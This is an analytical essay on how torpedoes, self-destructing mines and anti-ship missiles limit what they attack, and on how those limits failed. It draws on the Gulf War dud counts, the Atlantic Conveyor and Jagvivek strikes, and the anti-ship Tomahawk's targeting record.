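The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* mentions safeguards on some wartime homing torpedoes, including anti-circular-run devices and a straight run to the vicinity of the target before homing began. The straight run was meant to keep the torpedo from turning on the noise of its own submarine. This works if the submarine does not follow the torpedo toward the target and no friendly vessel is near the target when homing begins.

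After the war, these safeguards became settings that the crew chose for each mission. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes a torpedo built between 1949 and 1952 for which the crew could set the course and distance of the initial run, the upper and lower limits of the search, and whether the torpedo circled left or right. The final settings reached the torpedo through a cable that separated as the torpedo left the tube, after which the crew could not correct them.

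Another wartime safeguard was a rule that Allied aircrews should not drop homing torpedoes when working with surface ships against submarines. The rule could protect only ships the aircrews knew about, and the precautions as a whole were not perfect. The Naval Submarine League records that a homing torpedo chased HMS Biter, a British escort carrier.

### Depth as a stand-in for "submarine"

The American Mark 24 torpedo, nicknamed Fido, was limited in the type of target it could attack, although it could not identify a target. CNAS calls it the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions, and it entered combat in May 1943. An aircraft dropped it near a submerged German submarine. It then circled at a set depth, used hydrophones spaced around its body to detect the submarine's propellers, and steered towards the sound.

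The torpedo was meant to cripple the submarine and force it to the surface, where aircraft and ships could attack it. The Naval Submarine League reports that the Navy ordered 10,000 of the torpedoes but cut the order to 4,000 because they were so successful. According to the World War II Database, the battery lasted about 15 minutes at 12 knots and limited the torpedo's range to 5,000 metres, so a torpedo that found no target could not go far.

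The torpedo steered towards the loudest noise within its listening range, which might be the propellers of a friendly destroyer hunting the same submarine. The designers used depth rather than sound to tell the two apart. They added a ceiling switch that turned off homing when the torpedo rose above a preset depth, which the Naval Submarine League gives as about 40 feet and the World War II Database as 30. A torpedo has to come up to a ship's hull to hit it, but it can hit a submerged submarine while staying deep.

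This depth limit is more reliable than most limits that depend on a sensor. The torpedo only has to measure its own depth, not classify the noise it is following. It can get its depth from water pressure, which an enemy would find much harder to falsify than a navigation signal. If the switch works, the torpedo can follow the sound of a ship but cannot rise far enough to hit the hull.

The substitution is wrong for a surfaced submarine, because the ceiling protects it as if it were a ship. That mistake did the Allies little harm, since they could attack a surfaced submarine with other weapons. A ship with a very deep hull is a more serious case. If the hull reached 35 feet below the surface, a 40-foot ceiling would leave a five-foot margin, but a 30-foot ceiling would let the torpedo keep homing at the depth of the keel.

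Depth also cannot distinguish a friendly submarine from an enemy one. The torpedo will attack a friendly submarine below the ceiling as readily as a German one, so the attack's planners have to keep their own submarines out of the area. Decades later, the planners of CAPTOR minefields also assumed that friendly submarines would stay away, even though that mine's acoustic detection was far more selective.

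Submarines that fired homing torpedoes at escort ships used the same idea in reverse. A floor switch turned off homing below a set depth, so the torpedo could attack ships but not the submerged submarine that had launched it. The switch protected the submarine only while it stayed below that depth. Tang was on the surface when it fired its last torpedo, so a floor switch would not have protected it.

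## Mines and submunitions that destroy themselves

A torpedo finishes its run within minutes, but a land mine may stay active for days or weeks on ground that people will later want to cross. Aircraft and artillery can scatter thousands of mines at once, often in places where the side that laid them cannot retrieve them. Armies that wanted to keep using such mines promised that the mines would stop working on their own, and in 1996 governments agreed on how often the mines may fail to do so.

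### Ten per cent, then one in a thousand

The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) defines self-destruction and self-deactivation, and its Technical Annex limits how often they may fail in anti-personnel mines that an army delivers from a distance. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up feature that deactivates it. Together, the two features must leave no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still working as a mine after 120 days.

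If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and every one arms, up to 1,000 may still be live after 30 days and up to 10 after 120 days. The annex gives no figure for the three months in between, while the batteries are running down.

The limits apply only to how manufacturers design and build the mines, so a type that meets them in testing would seem to comply even if it does worse on a particular battlefield. They count only activated mines, not those that land without arming. They also treat a mine as stopped once it no longer functions as a mine, even though it still contains explosive.

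The treaty sets no figures for anti-vehicle mines and requires only what is feasible. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same two limits as scattered ones, unless soldiers fence, mark and watch the minefield and clear it before they leave. The treaty came into force on 3 December 1998 and allowed states to delay compliance for older mines by up to nine years. The United Nations' official record of who has joined, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, lists 106 parties.

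### Two failures and one hard landing

The figure of one in 1,000 appears to come from multiplying two failure rates. If self-destruction fails in 10 per cent of mines and the back-up fails in 1 per cent, the product is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one mine in 1,000.

That calculation is valid only if the two failures are independent, meaning that a mine whose self-destruction has failed is no more likely than any other to have a faulty back-up. In general, the probability of both failing is the probability that self-destruction fails multiplied by the probability that the back-up fails *in a mine whose self-destruction has already failed*. A manufacturer who tests the back-up on ordinary mines does not measure that second probability.

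Damage on landing could easily make the two numbers differ. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 mines hit rock and the impact ruins both features. Of the other 9,950 mines, 950 have a self-destruction failure and 50 have a back-up failure, and by chance about five have both. That leaves 55 live mines, more than five times the limit, even though each feature fails as often as before.

| How the failures fall among 10,000 mines | Self-destruction fails | Back-up fails | Both fail |
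|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 50 hard landings ruin both; the rest fail independently | 1,000 | 100 | about 55 |
| Every back-up failure is in a mine that also failed to self-destruct | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

A shared cause of failure can also help. If one battery powers both the self-destruction and the mine's sensor, a dead battery stops the mine from blowing itself up but also leaves it inert. The dangerous faults are those that stop the clock and leave the battery charged. It is hard to tell from a design drawing which kind of fault will be more common, so it is safer to test whole mines for the full period, on ground like that where soldiers will use them. The treaty allows for this because its limit of one in 1,000 applies to the two features in combination. Testing them together also removes the need to assume that they fail independently.

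The same problem arises between one mine and the next. An average of one live mine in 1,000 doesn't show how the live mines are spread across fields, which matters a great deal to a farmer. The average could mean ten live mines in every field of 10,000, or 1,000 in one field, perhaps from a bad batch, and none in the next 99.

### What a contractor found in Kuwait

The US armed services recorded using 117,634 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Their timers were set for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Nearly all were Gators, a mixture of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines that aircraft released from cluster bombs. The Marines also fired a few hundred mines from artillery, half of them an anti-tank type called RAAM and half an anti-personnel type called ADAM.

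The Pentagon claimed that self-destruction worked in 99.99 per cent of such mines and that the battery back-up was even more reliable. It had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years, and none was live afterwards. This is strong evidence that the mines were reliable under proving-ground conditions. If one mine in 22,000 had stayed live there, the testers would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of finding no live mines.

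At the claimed rate, the mines used in the war should have left about 12 duds. Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), an American company that Kuwait hired to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, reported finding 1,977.

| Mine | Used in the whole war | Found in one sector | Found as a share of used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gator, anti-tank | 89,235 | 205 | 0.2% |
| Gator, anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
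| RAAM, anti-tank | 432 | 746 | 173% |
| ADAM, anti-personnel | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| Total | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% |

The RAAM figures can't both be right. The Department of Defense pointed this out in its reply to GAO and complained that the contractor had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. The contractor may well have done so, but the records of use are also unreliable. The Army could not say whether it had laid two more minefields, and according to an Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them.

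The Gator figures are also odd. The same bombs released both types of mine, about three anti-tank mines for every anti-personnel one, so the two should have landed in the sector in roughly that ratio. But CMS found four times as many anti-personnel duds as anti-tank duds, which means that each anti-personnel mine was about 13 times as likely to turn up as a dud. The anti-personnel mines may have failed that much more often, but misidentified mines could also explain some of the difference.

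Even so, the mistakes would have to be enormous to bring the count down to what the Pentagon's rate predicts. Without any of the artillery mines, the count still includes 1,046 Gators, about 90 times the number expected from the whole war. CMS had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since Kuwait paid it for the area it cleared, not for each item it found. GAO also noted that the Pentagon's project manager for mines had visited the clearance work and thought the company's records thorough and accurate. The Army later used the same data in a study of the cost of cleaning up unexploded ordnance.

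### Mines that never armed

The Pentagon could have defended itself better than it did by pointing to mines that never armed. In tests of the Gator, 99 per cent of the mines survived landing, and of those, 97 per cent of the anti-tank type and 95 per cent of the anti-personnel type armed. If the same rates applied in wartime, about 4,000 Gators landed intact but did not arm. An unarmed mine presumably does not destroy itself on schedule, so CMS could have found nearly 2,000 duds even if 99.99 per cent of the armed mines had blown up on time.

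Another test, of 564 Volcano mines, fits this explanation. Sixty-six mines failed, including 24 duds that had not armed, and testers classed only one of the failures as hazardous.

The count cannot give a failure rate for self-destruction, because nobody knows how many mines fell in that sector, how many of the duds had armed, or how many the clearance teams misidentified. But unless the count is badly wrong, far more mines stayed on the ground than the figure of 99.99 per cent suggests. The distinction between an unarmed mine and a failed one matters to an engineer but doesn't much help the person who finds it. A 1998 Army field manual tells soldiers to treat any mine they find after its time has expired as unexploded ordnance.

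The same manual states that 2 to 5 per cent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, which is 200 to 500 times the Pentagon's rate. For the Gulf War, that would mean about 2,400 to 5,900 mines. The manual's rate is still well within the treaty's first limit of 10 per cent, so an army could comply with that limit and leave thousands of mines behind.

Later tests also found rates closer to the manual's, or worse. An Army study in 2000 put the dud rate of RAAM mines at over 7 per cent with short timers and over 10 per cent with long ones. The Army suspended a batch of ADAM mines that failed a stockpile test. It also temporarily stopped using SLAM, a hand-placed munition, because it did not destroy itself at the selected time, and warned soldiers never to approach an armed one. All American mines since 1970 have used the same design for self-destruction and self-deactivation, so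 GAO thought they might all suffer similar failures.

Ground conditions can make many mines fail for the same reason. According to Army manuals, self-destructing mines are less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides, vegetation and hard surfaces, and 5 to 15 per cent of scattered mines come to rest on their edges. On concrete or asphalt, mines can break apart. In Kuwait, Marines found that the wind kept moving the sand, burying mines on the surface and uncovering buried ones. A proving ground can reproduce some of these conditions, but relying on its results means assuming that the battlefield will resemble it.

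A flat battery does not remove every danger either. Several former CMS staff told GAO about what they thought were Gator duds exploding more than a year after the war with nothing to set them off, and guessed that the desert heat was responsible. They were relying on memory and could not examine the mines afterwards, but all of the batteries should have run down long before. In a separate test, one anti-tank mine did nothing when triggered, then activated when someone picked it up and shook it.

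### Timers that nobody passed on

A timer helps soldiers only if they know where the mines are and when the time runs out, and in the Gulf War they often did not. According to Army reports collected by GAO, American units on the ground offensive manoeuvred through Gator minefields that nobody had told them about. A Pentagon fact sheet said it was "next to impossible to obtain" the locations and timer settings and pass them to commanders on the ground.

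A mine destroys itself between 80 and 100 per cent of the way through its set time, so a four-hour mine may explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes. Because the timing is inexact, disposal teams normally wait 22 days before approaching Gator duds, in case one explodes late. That is roughly the longest setting, 15 days, plus another 50 per cent.

The services attributed 81 of their 1,364 casualties in the war to land mines, and none of the 81 to American mines. The evidence for that is incomplete, because mines and other explosives are often confused in the records. One soldier, for example, hit a trip wire and set off a mine according to one document, but stepped on an Iraqi cluster bomb according to another. GAO concluded that American mines might have caused some of the 142 casualties from unidentified or possibly misidentified munitions, and that there was no way of knowing. The Department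 of Defense objected that there was no evidence that American mines had caused any of them.

### Submunitions without a timer

A submunition is any munition that separates from a larger one to do its job. The Gator mine is one, and so are the bomblets in an ordinary cluster bomb. Those bomblets are supposed to explode on impact. In 1991, the American ones that GAO discusses generally had no self-destruct mechanism in case they failed to explode.

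CMS found 117,845 dud bomblets of this kind in its sector, about 60 times the number of mines it found. The armed forces had used millions of bomblets, so the count does not show that they were 60 times less reliable than the mines. But they clearly failed more often than planners had assumed. The Pentagon had reported dud rates of 2 to 4 per cent. A disposal commander estimated at least 15 to 20 per cent for some Army types in one division's area, and disposal teams put the rate for Air Force types at 40 per cent in another area, where the sand was soft.

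A dud rate that seems tolerable for a single bomblet leaves many duds when one weapon carries hundreds. One type of Army rocket held 644. One Pentagon document gives a dud rate of 10 to 20 per cent for these bomblets in the war, which means each rocket would have left between 64 and 129 duds. An Army manual estimated that about half of all such duds are armed and hazardous.

The duds created unplanned minefields. Bomblets covered 20 miles of the 1st Cavalry Division's route into Kuwait. Its tracked vehicles got through without trouble, but disposal teams needed about five days to clear two lanes for the wheeled supply trucks behind them. The services attributed 80 American casualties, including 22 deaths, to unexploded cluster munitions, almost as many casualties as they attributed to all land mines.

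After the war, Pentagon reports recommended putting self-destruct mechanisms in bomblets as well. These would probably have helped a good deal, even with a failure rate far above 0.01 per cent. If 10 per cent of bomblets fail on impact and a back-up destroys nine in ten of those, 1 per cent are left. Like the earlier calculation, this assumes that the two failures are independent. That might be true when soft sand cushions the fuze and leaves the back-up unharmed, but a landing that breaks the fuze might also break the back-up.

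### Why armies want mines that expire

Mines slow attackers, push them towards ground where the defender can concentrate fire, and let fewer soldiers hold a given stretch of front. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, made this case in a memo of 2 December 2025 from the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2025). He added that mines protect units from attackers on foot and from being outflanked.

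A timer also has a military advantage, because an army may later need the ground itself. When the Pentagon relaxed its mine policy in 2020, Vic Mercado, then performing the duties of an assistant secretary of defense, cited the ability "to deny terrain temporarily". He argued that giving up mines would risk American lives, especially early in a war against a much larger enemy, and that a self-destruct mechanism with a back-up would keep the mines from threatening civilians after the fighting ended.

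Evidence from the Gulf War only weakly supports this argument. GAO found no service report that credited American mines with any enemy losses, and no evidence that they had limited enemy movement. Some effects may have gone unrecorded, since an enemy who sees a minefield and turns back leaves little trace. There is better evidence that some American commanders avoided using mines, including those with timers, on ground that their troops or allies might have to cross, because they feared killing their own soldiers.

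In reports after the war, the military asked for scatterable mines that a commander could switch off to let friendly troops through and then switch back on. Hegseth's memo, 34 years later, allowed the services to buy systems that people can activate and deactivate remotely. Such a weapon would not depend entirely on settings chosen beforehand, but it would need a communications link that an enemy might jam.

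### American policy since 1996

American rules have generally favoured mines with timers over those without. A 1996 presidential directive limited the use of two older types of anti-personnel mine, which stay active for years, to Korea and to mine-clearance training. The 2020 policy kept the ban on operational use of "persistent" mines, the Pentagon's term for mines without self-destruction and self-deactivation, but allowed the use of other anti-personnel mines outside Korea.

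Officials defended that change by citing a chance of 6 in a million that an anti-personnel mine would still be active after its set period, according to The Washington Times (2020). So small a chance is hard to establish by testing. Testers would need about 500,000 mines in a row without a failure to show it by counting alone with the usual 95 per cent confidence, more than seven times the number in the tests that the Pentagon described in 2002. If officials calculated the figure by multiplying two separate failure rates, it also depends on the two kinds of failure being independent.

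The Biden administration adopted a stricter policy in 2022, but in November and December 2024 it announced that it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine as a "limited exception" to its ban on transfers. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* adds that it is unclear whether the Trump administration continued the deliveries. In The Moscow Times' *U.S. Cites Changing Russian Tactics as Reason for Reversing Landmine Policy* (2024), Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defense, explained that Russia was now sending infantry ahead of its armoured vehicles and that Ukraine needed something to slow them down.

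Hegseth's memo cancelled the Pentagon's rules for carrying out the 2022 policy. It set an interim policy, ordered a review within 90 days and removed all express limits on where American forces may use mines. The ban on persistent mines stayed in place. Under the interim rules, every mine must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and must have a back-up that deactivates it, whether soldiers lay it by hand or deliver it from a distance.

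The Department of War went further than the treaty by setting a time limit for anti-vehicle mines. But the interim policy gives no maximum failure rate of its own, so none applies to these mines. It does require the services to keep checking the reliability of the mechanisms in stockpiled mines. The memo also describes mines that "reliably" destroy and deactivate themselves as an appropriate answer to humanitarian risk. Given what happened in Kuwait, that claim of reliability needs some evidence from outside the proving ground.

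### The humanitarian reply

FCNL (2022), a Quaker lobby group in Washington, argues in a brief it has since updated that self-destruct systems often fail and leave mines dangerous for decades. Evidence from the Gulf War supports the claim that they often fail, at least compared with what the Pentagon claimed. It is less certain that mines with a battery back-up stay dangerous for decades, because most of them should stop working as mines within months.

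A stronger objection from clearance work is that the treaty's figures describe the number of working mines, but land stays out of use until somebody removes the dead ones too. If 10,000 mines meet both treaty limits exactly, then after 120 days 10 still work and another 990 lie there with their explosive inside, and nobody can safely assume which are live. A family deciding whether to plough the field faces 1,000 suspicious objects, and a clearance team has to treat every one as if it might explode.

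Critics also object to what mines do while the timer is still running. Amnesty International responded to Hegseth's memo by calling anti-personnel mines indiscriminate weapons. Either a soldier or a child can set off a mine with a 15-day timer at any point in that period, even if the mine works perfectly. Shortening the period reduces that danger but does not remove it. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which the United States has never joined, therefore bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that expire.

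Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and that at least 84 per cent of all recorded casualties were civilians. These figures include other unexploded munitions and do not separate mines with timers from mines without them, so they cannot be used to judge whether timers work.

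The Mine Ban Treaty is also losing members. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026. Poland is moving to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, according to the latest Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by campaigners quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty's operation during its war with Russia, although the treaty does not allow this. Human Rights Watch says Ukraine has since made, acquired and used new anti-personnel mines, including some delivered by drone.

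Russia has never joined the treaty and uses drones in the same way. At UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), the Monitor's editors said that since late 2023 Russian forces had posted images indicating that drones had delivered at least four types of anti-personnel mine and two types of anti-vehicle mine. A mine dropped by a drone would presumably count as remotely delivered under Amended Protocol II, so any anti-personnel mines that a state bound by the protocol drops this way should meet the 10 per cent and one-in-1,000 limits. Drones make it easy to lay a few mines at a time in many places, which may make it harder to keep the records the protocol requires.

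### Gators near Shiraz

Pictures posted online on 26 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, showed small round munitions scattered in a residential area outside the Iranian city of Shiraz. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that four munitions experts had identified them for the Washington Post as BLU-91/B mines, the anti-tank part of the Gator system. The United States is the only party to the war known to have the system. If American forces dropped the mines, it appears to be their first use of land mines in more than two decades.

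The identification of the mines is fairly secure, but the evidence about who used them and whether they killed anyone is weaker. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* says that the network could not independently verify the images and that US Central Command declined to comment. The new Landmine Monitor says only that American forces "may have used" the mines. The reports of deaths come from Iranian accounts. The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* quotes the news agency Tasnim as saying that the objects looked like canned food and had killed several people around the village of Kafari.

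The BLU-91/B is one of the two Gator types that CMS reported finding in Kuwait. It is an anti-vehicle mine, so neither the Mine Ban Treaty nor the 10 per cent limit applies to it. It is designed to explode when a large vehicle disturbs its magnetic field. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that other kinds of vehicle could also set it off, and that it might explode by itself hours or days after landing, when its self-destruct time ran out.

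The safety mechanism that makes a mine destroy itself is also a danger to villagers. The BLU-91/B has three settings for its self-destruct delay, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal, an archive of weapons images. Someone who finds one on a path cannot know which setting the crew chose or how much of the time has already passed. Amended Protocol II requires effective advance warning of mines that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

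## Anti-ship missiles that lose their planned target

A ship keeps moving while a missile flies towards it, so before launching a fire-and-forget anti-ship missile, the crew predicts where the target will be when the missile arrives. The missile then follows a fixed sequence. It flies towards the predicted position on a preset course, switches on its seeker nearby, usually a small radar in the nose, and searches for an object that fits its target profile. If it finds one, it steers into it. If it finds nothing, it may search a wider area, but its flight ends when it reaches a preset limit or runs out of fuel.

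A person chooses the ship, but the missile receives only a position and a description, which may be as crude as "a large radar echo". Planners assume that the intended ship will be the only object in the search area that fits the description. If another ship also fits, the missile can attack it instead, even when every part works as designed.

Keeping the seeker off until late in the flight gives the enemy less warning. It also stops the missile from reacting to ships along the way, much as a straight initial run did for some wartime homing torpedoes. But it does not protect a ship close to the target.

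### How Atlantic Conveyor became the larger echo

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine Navy jets launched two Exocets, French-built anti-ship missiles, at the ships around the British aircraft carriers. Both missiles hit Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and stores for the British forces. Twelve crew members died, including the captain.

The website *Atlantic Conveyor* reconstructs the attack from research by Gordon Brooks, who plotted the positions of the ships, aircraft and missiles and consulted people who were there. His account is not the official board of inquiry's. The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falklands Conflict* describes the file containing the board's papers as open but not available online.

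The pilots flew low to avoid British radar and twice climbed briefly to search with their own. The second time, they saw one small echo with two large ones behind it. They picked the largest, passed the information to the missiles, fired and turned for home. On Brooks's plot, the small echo was most probably the frigate HMS Ambuscade, and the large ones were the carrier HMS Hermes and Atlantic Conveyor. Both large ships were on the same course, so the bigger one, Hermes, would also have given the bigger echo.

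A report sent from Hermes that evening named her as the target, according to the archive summary in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands*. The report is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ambuscade lay on the same line of sight and the captains of both ships thought the missiles were coming for them.

The British ships had about three minutes to react. Hermes and Ambuscade fired chaff, clouds of reflective material that create false radar echoes, and Hermes turned her bow towards the missiles to make her echo smaller. The missiles switched on their radars about five miles from where Hermes had been. Chaff may have distracted them at first, but according to the reconstruction, they had rejected it by the time they passed Ambuscade and were searching for a new target. Hermes was now bow-on and Atlantic Conveyor almost side-on, so Atlantic Conveyor gave the larger echo despite being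 the smaller ship. David Bass, a lookout on Hermes, told the press that the missile was coming towards his ship when it suddenly bore to the right and hit Atlantic Conveyor.

The decoys may have helped to save Hermes, but they probably did not send the missiles into Atlantic Conveyor. The missiles hit her because of the heading she had been ordered to take. She carried no chaff, and her captain could not point her bow at the missiles because cluster bombs were stored there, so the safest option was to point her stern at them. The missiles were coming from a bearing of 310 degrees, which made the safest heading 130, a turn of 40 degrees to port from her course of 170. Hermes instead ordered her to turn to port onto 040, which took her past the safest heading and towards one exactly side-on to the missiles.

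The website suggests that someone meant "port 40 degrees" and sent "port, 040". This is a guess, but it fits the numbers. Neither Admiral Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, nor the captain of Hermes could explain the order. Woodward had written that he was prepared to lose a big merchant ship rather than a carrier, but he denied that he would have authorised turning a ship into danger when it had no chaff.

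The pilots had assumed that the carrier would still give the largest echo when the missiles began searching with their own radar. This was probably true at launch but false a few minutes later, because two ships had turned. The ship hit instead happened to be full of military stores, and the loss of ten helicopters forced British marines to cross the island on foot. The missiles compared only radar echoes, so a neutral ship of the same size and at the same angle would presumably have drawn them just as well.

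Accounts conflict on whether the warheads exploded on impact or after penetrating the hull, according to *On This Day*, a page from the British naval veterans' association RNA Norwich. Unburnt missile propellant helped start the fire that destroyed the ship. The warhead is therefore not the only danger in an anti-ship missile, and six years later a missile without an explosive warhead killed a man.

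### The freighter in the closed range

On 12 December 1988, an F/A-18 jet from the carrier USS Constellation fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile at an old hulk during an exercise north-west of the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The missile instead hit the Jagvivek, a 550-foot Indian freighter bound for Singapore. The Harpoon was a practice round, but it weighed about 1,000 pounds and flew at 684 mph. It tore into the ship's superstructure near the radio room and killed a 36-year-old crewman.

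The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) gives two accounts of why the ship was there. According to the Navy, the Jagvivek had entered a missile range of several thousand square miles that the Navy had closed to shipping. The Navy said it had issued a notice four days earlier and broadcast warnings over marine radio. A Navy spokesman added that searching the area for ships before firing was standard practice, and that he would find it hard to believe nobody had done so that day.

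The ship's captain, P. M. Mirchandani, said instead that the range had given him a course to steer and then told him he was clear of the danger area. The missile hit about 40 minutes later. The Navy promised to investigate everything, including his claim, but newspaper reports from that week do not establish who was right.

By the Navy's account, the range relied on a notice to keep ships away and a search to find any that came anyway, and both failed. The captain's account is more damaging, because it means range staff knew about the ship, directed it and still told the crew it was safe. A freighter making 15 knots covers 10 nautical miles in 40 minutes, so a ship that was clear when the message came could have been far from that position when the missile arrived.

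The Navy said that the Jagvivek had "diverted" the missile, which suggests that the ship acted on it, but its prepared statement conceded that the missile had been fired close enough to the freighter's path to guide on her instead of the hulk. The aircraft was beyond visual range of both ships, so the pilot could not have seen the danger. Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship killing 1* (1988) also reported the Navy's point that the area was closed to commercial shipping. The closure was a rule for captains and did not change what the missile's radar could detect.

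The flight was too short for the Jagvivek to have moved far, so the ship must already have been near the missile's path when the pilot fired. At the speed the Navy gave, a Harpoon covers its nominal range of 65 miles in less than six minutes, and a freighter at 15 knots moves only about a mile and a half in that time.

### How the search area grows with time

During a longer flight, the target also has more time to leave its predicted position. Suppose an aircraft loses sight of a warship that can make 30 knots. An hour later, the warship may be anywhere within 30 nautical miles of where it was last seen. The table shows how quickly this area grows, and how many other ships it would contain if there were one for every 500 square nautical miles of sea. All the numbers are invented.

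| Time since the sighting | Farthest the target can have gone (nautical miles) | Area it may be in (square nautical miles) | Other ships in that area, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 3 | 28 | 0.06 |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 710 | 1.4 |
| 60 minutes | 30 | 2,800 | 5.7 |
| 90 minutes | 45 | 6,400 | 13 |

The target's time to move is counted from the sighting, not the launch. A missile flying at 500 knots takes half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles. If the sighting was already half an hour old when the crew fired, the target has had an hour to move by the time the missile arrives, and the third row applies.

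In general, the average number of other ships that could draw the missile is

*N* = *D* × *f* × π(*vt*)²

where *D* is the number of other ships per square nautical mile, *f* is the share of them that fit the target profile, *v* is the target's top speed and *t* is the time since anyone last saw it. The table assumes that every ship fits, so *f* is 1. Because the time is squared, doubling it quadruples the number of possible substitutes.

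A planner can make the missile search the whole area or only part of it, and both choices have drawbacks. Suppose an hour has passed and the area contains five other ships that fit the target profile. If the missile searches everywhere, meets the ships in random order and attacks the first one, it will hit the right ship one time in six. If it searches only within 15 nautical miles of the original sighting, it will meet far fewer of the other ships, but it will cover only a quarter of the area. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, this narrower search will fail to find it three times in four.

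These odds are close to the worst case. A planner who knows the target's course and speed can predict its position and start the search there. If the estimated velocity is off by no more than 5 knots, after an hour the target will be within 5 nautical miles of the predicted position, an area of 79 square nautical miles. That area still grows with the square of the elapsed time, and a warship that suspects an attack may well change course.

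### The first anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy ran into this problem with an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, which it began developing in the late 1970s. The missile had a 1,000-pound conventional warhead and a guidance system derived from the Harpoon's. *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a post on the blog Naval Gazing, explains how the Navy tried to make the missile work at a range of 250 nautical miles. The post takes most of its details on targeting from a book by the naval analyst Norman Friedman.

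No sensor on a ship could find and identify a target that far away. The Soviet Navy used aircraft to spot targets and send updates to its missiles in flight, but American submarines relied on stealth and could not coordinate this way. The US Navy instead combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders into one picture of the traffic at sea. Many sources reported only occasionally, so computers filled the gaps by projecting each ship forward at its estimated course and speed. In the early 1970s, such data typically took several hours to reach the ship that would fire. The finished system usually cut the delay to less than an hour.

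Planners then chose the route that gave the missile the best chance of detecting its target without also detecting merchant ships. They therefore needed the merchant ships' positions too, and those were also going out of date. On arrival, the missile flew a search pattern that used so much fuel that its effective range was about 250 nautical miles, although it could fly 450 in total.

The missile also had a receiver that detected radar signals typical of the intended target. In the formula above, this reduces *f*, the share of other ships that fit. If only one ship in 20 carries the right kind of radar, the 5.7 substitutes in the third row fall to about 0.3. A freighter would be very unlikely to carry one, so the receiver should have protected neutral ships well. It worked only if the target's radar was on, but warships tend to switch theirs on when they detect an incoming missile. According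 to some reports, the receiver could recognise only a radar on a two-ship class of Soviet helicopter carriers, which Naval Gazing finds a very odd choice.

Naval Gazing also describes a 1980s simulation in which the Navy's planners fired 139 of these missiles. Seventeen hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ships, and the other 61 presumably hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90 per cent to hit the intended ship, but only 12 per cent did. The post gives no source for these figures, so they are best treated as an illustration. If they are right, about one hit in ten was on a neutral ship, even with the planned routes and the radar receiver.

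How bad this result is depends on what the missile was for. Naval Gazing argues that half the missiles hitting some enemy ship was not a poor performance, and in a battle against a large fleet a substitute may be nearly as useful as the original target. By that standard, the 53 substitutes would be successes and only the eight neutral ships would be a serious failure. If the missile had been promised to strike one particular ship, all 61 would be failures.

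### Why the Navy gave it up

The Navy kept the missile for only a short time, and there are two explanations. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes this to targeting. The fleet could not yet identify ships several hundred miles away, and the missile was slower than sound, so a fast ship could move a long way during the missile's flight. Naval Gazing also describes great dissatisfaction with the missile's accuracy but adds that the Navy quickly discarded it once the Cold War ended. The Navy then converted the missiles to attack targets on land.

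The targeting problem cannot fully explain the timing, because it was there from the start and the Navy had been reducing it. The end of the Cold War also changed how much risk the missile was worth. Its defenders had argued that the constant threat of attack from far beyond the horizon would disrupt the Soviet fleet, and that this disruption might matter more than the hits. That argument lost most of its force once the Soviet threat was gone, while the danger to neutral ships remained. Probably both the targeting problem and the end of the Cold War mattered, and the Navy stopped accepting the problem when it no longer had a strong reason to.

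The surveillance system was more successful than the missile it was built to support. During the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition blockading Iraq used it to direct ships and aircraft to suspicious vessels. A slightly outdated position mattered little for this purpose, because a boarding party could still find the ship and search beneath cargo such as baby food for artillery shells.

### What newer missiles promise

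Some newer missiles receive updates in flight, which reduces the time since the target was last sighted, and some have better sensors, which reduce the number of other ships that match the target's description.

C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015) describes an example of the first approach, based on an account from Raytheon, the missile's maker. In a January 2015 test, a Tomahawk flew a planned mission until a surveillance aircraft sent fresh target data to a control centre in California. The centre updated the missile, which then hit a moving ship. If the last update comes six minutes before the missile starts to look for its target, the first row of the table applies however long the flight has been. But this approach needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and the mission is no longer completely fixed at launch.

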